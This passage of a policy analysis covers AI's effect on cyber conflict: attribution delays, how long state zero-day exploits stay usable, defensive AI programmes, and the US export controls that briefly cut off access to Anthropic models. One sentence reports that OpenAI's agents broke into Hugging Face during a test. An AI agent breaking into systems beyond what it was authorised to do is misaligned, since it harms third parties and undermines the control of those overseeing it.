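Armed forces depend on civilian ports, railways, fuel and telephone networks, many of them run by companies with ordinary security. An enemy might gain an advantage just by disrupting these enough to delay troop movements by a few days. After the NotPetya attack, Maersk kept about 80 per cent of its shipments moving by hand. Commercial customers can usually wait for the rest, but an army that needs one particular ship may not be able to. Small suppliers are the obvious weak point. Horne has also accused Russia of sustained attempts to get into British military networks directly.

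Identifying an attacker takes far longer than attacking. Some Artex users needed less than three hours to take control, whereas Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. AI widens this gap by shortening the attack. It may also weaken the evidence of who was responsible, because the use of a tool that any criminal can download does not link an attack to a particular state.

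OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a laboratory's agents did the same to a rival country's power company, the victim could easily mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

Governments rarely have to respond to a cyberattack immediately. If the attack leaves their armed forces intact, they can spend months collecting evidence, as governments did after NotPetya. The danger is greatest when an attack comes during a military crisis and appears to disable warning systems or communications. Leaders may then feel they have to act before they know who is responsible or what the intruder intended. Intent is hard to determine because the same access can be used to spy or to prepare to cause damage.

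### States' own secret exploits

Intelligence agencies also keep zero-days for their own use, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. When software makers repair flaws in bulk, some of these exploits stop working. Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study for RAND, which drew on about 200 exploits, estimated that they stayed usable for almost seven years on average. At a constant rate of loss, an agency with 100 of them would lose about 13 in a year. If AI doubled the rate at which others found the same flaws, the agency would lose about 25, and with a tenfold increase about 77.

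The calculation assumes that defenders are as likely to find an agency's secret flaws as any others. Agencies probably prefer obscure flaws, so they may lose fewer than the calculation implies. Mosk found that zero-day attacks on the Glasswing firms' products stayed at about four a month, which also suggests that bulk repairs had not yet deprived many attackers of usable flaws by October 2026.

Repairing the flaws that exploits depend on would hurt some states more than others. A state with access to a strong AI model can replace its exploits cheaply, while one that buys them from commercial suppliers may pay more for exploits that stop working sooner. Losing exploits would also hurt police forces and spy agencies that use them against criminals and terrorists. The public would benefit because the repairs stop everyone from using the flaws.

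Well-equipped defenders also benefit from AI. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about, and the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. Google described this as the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempted exploit, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The British government is using frontier models to search its own code in a project called DROMOS, whose pilot found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK. The government has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro.

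The same projects may widen the gap between organisations. According to techUK, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, and those with old technology and little money to become more attractive targets.

### Unequal access between countries

American companies made up the great majority of the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic's ban on sales to China and Russia probably hinders Chinese defenders more than Chinese spies. The hacking group GTG-1002, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state, used Claude despite the ban, but a law-abiding Chinese software company cannot use Claude to check its own products. Flaws in those products may then go unfixed for longer, which also leaves customers in other countries who use Chinese equipment exposed to attack.

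American allies can use the models only as long as the US government allows it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos, and international customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

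Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, give this account in a paper that has not been peer reviewed. Lawyers they cite consider this the first time export controls have been used to restrict access to a running model. The controls had no published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. France's president responded that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

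The security benefit of the cut-off was doubtful. The White House acted after Amazon reported on what the models could do, but CyberScoop argues that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do the same. If so, the cut-off did little to hinder attackers but took away tools that defenders in allied countries had started to rely on. It lasted 19 days, too short to do much damage by itself. Its effect on planning will probably last longer, because a hospital or power company that builds its defences around a model has to assume that access could be cut off again.

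Most countries cannot build a national alternative. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems. The cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a government that can afford today's best model would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years to keep up.

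Satellite navigation is the most instructive precedent that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to respond to AI in the same way, because no assurance from a foreign government is fully credible. The analogy is imperfect because a finished satellite system stays useful for many years, while a national AI model could fall behind within months.

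Open-weight models are the cheapest way for countries to protect themselves against losing access to foreign AI, and the best of these models are now Chinese. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones, perhaps after criminals used them against Chinese targets. Other countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend negotiated guarantees of access, regional projects, open models that countries run on their own machines, and better basic security. Basic security is the only one of these that a country can pursue without anyone else's permission. They also think it matters most for now, since attackers still rely on familiar weaknesses.
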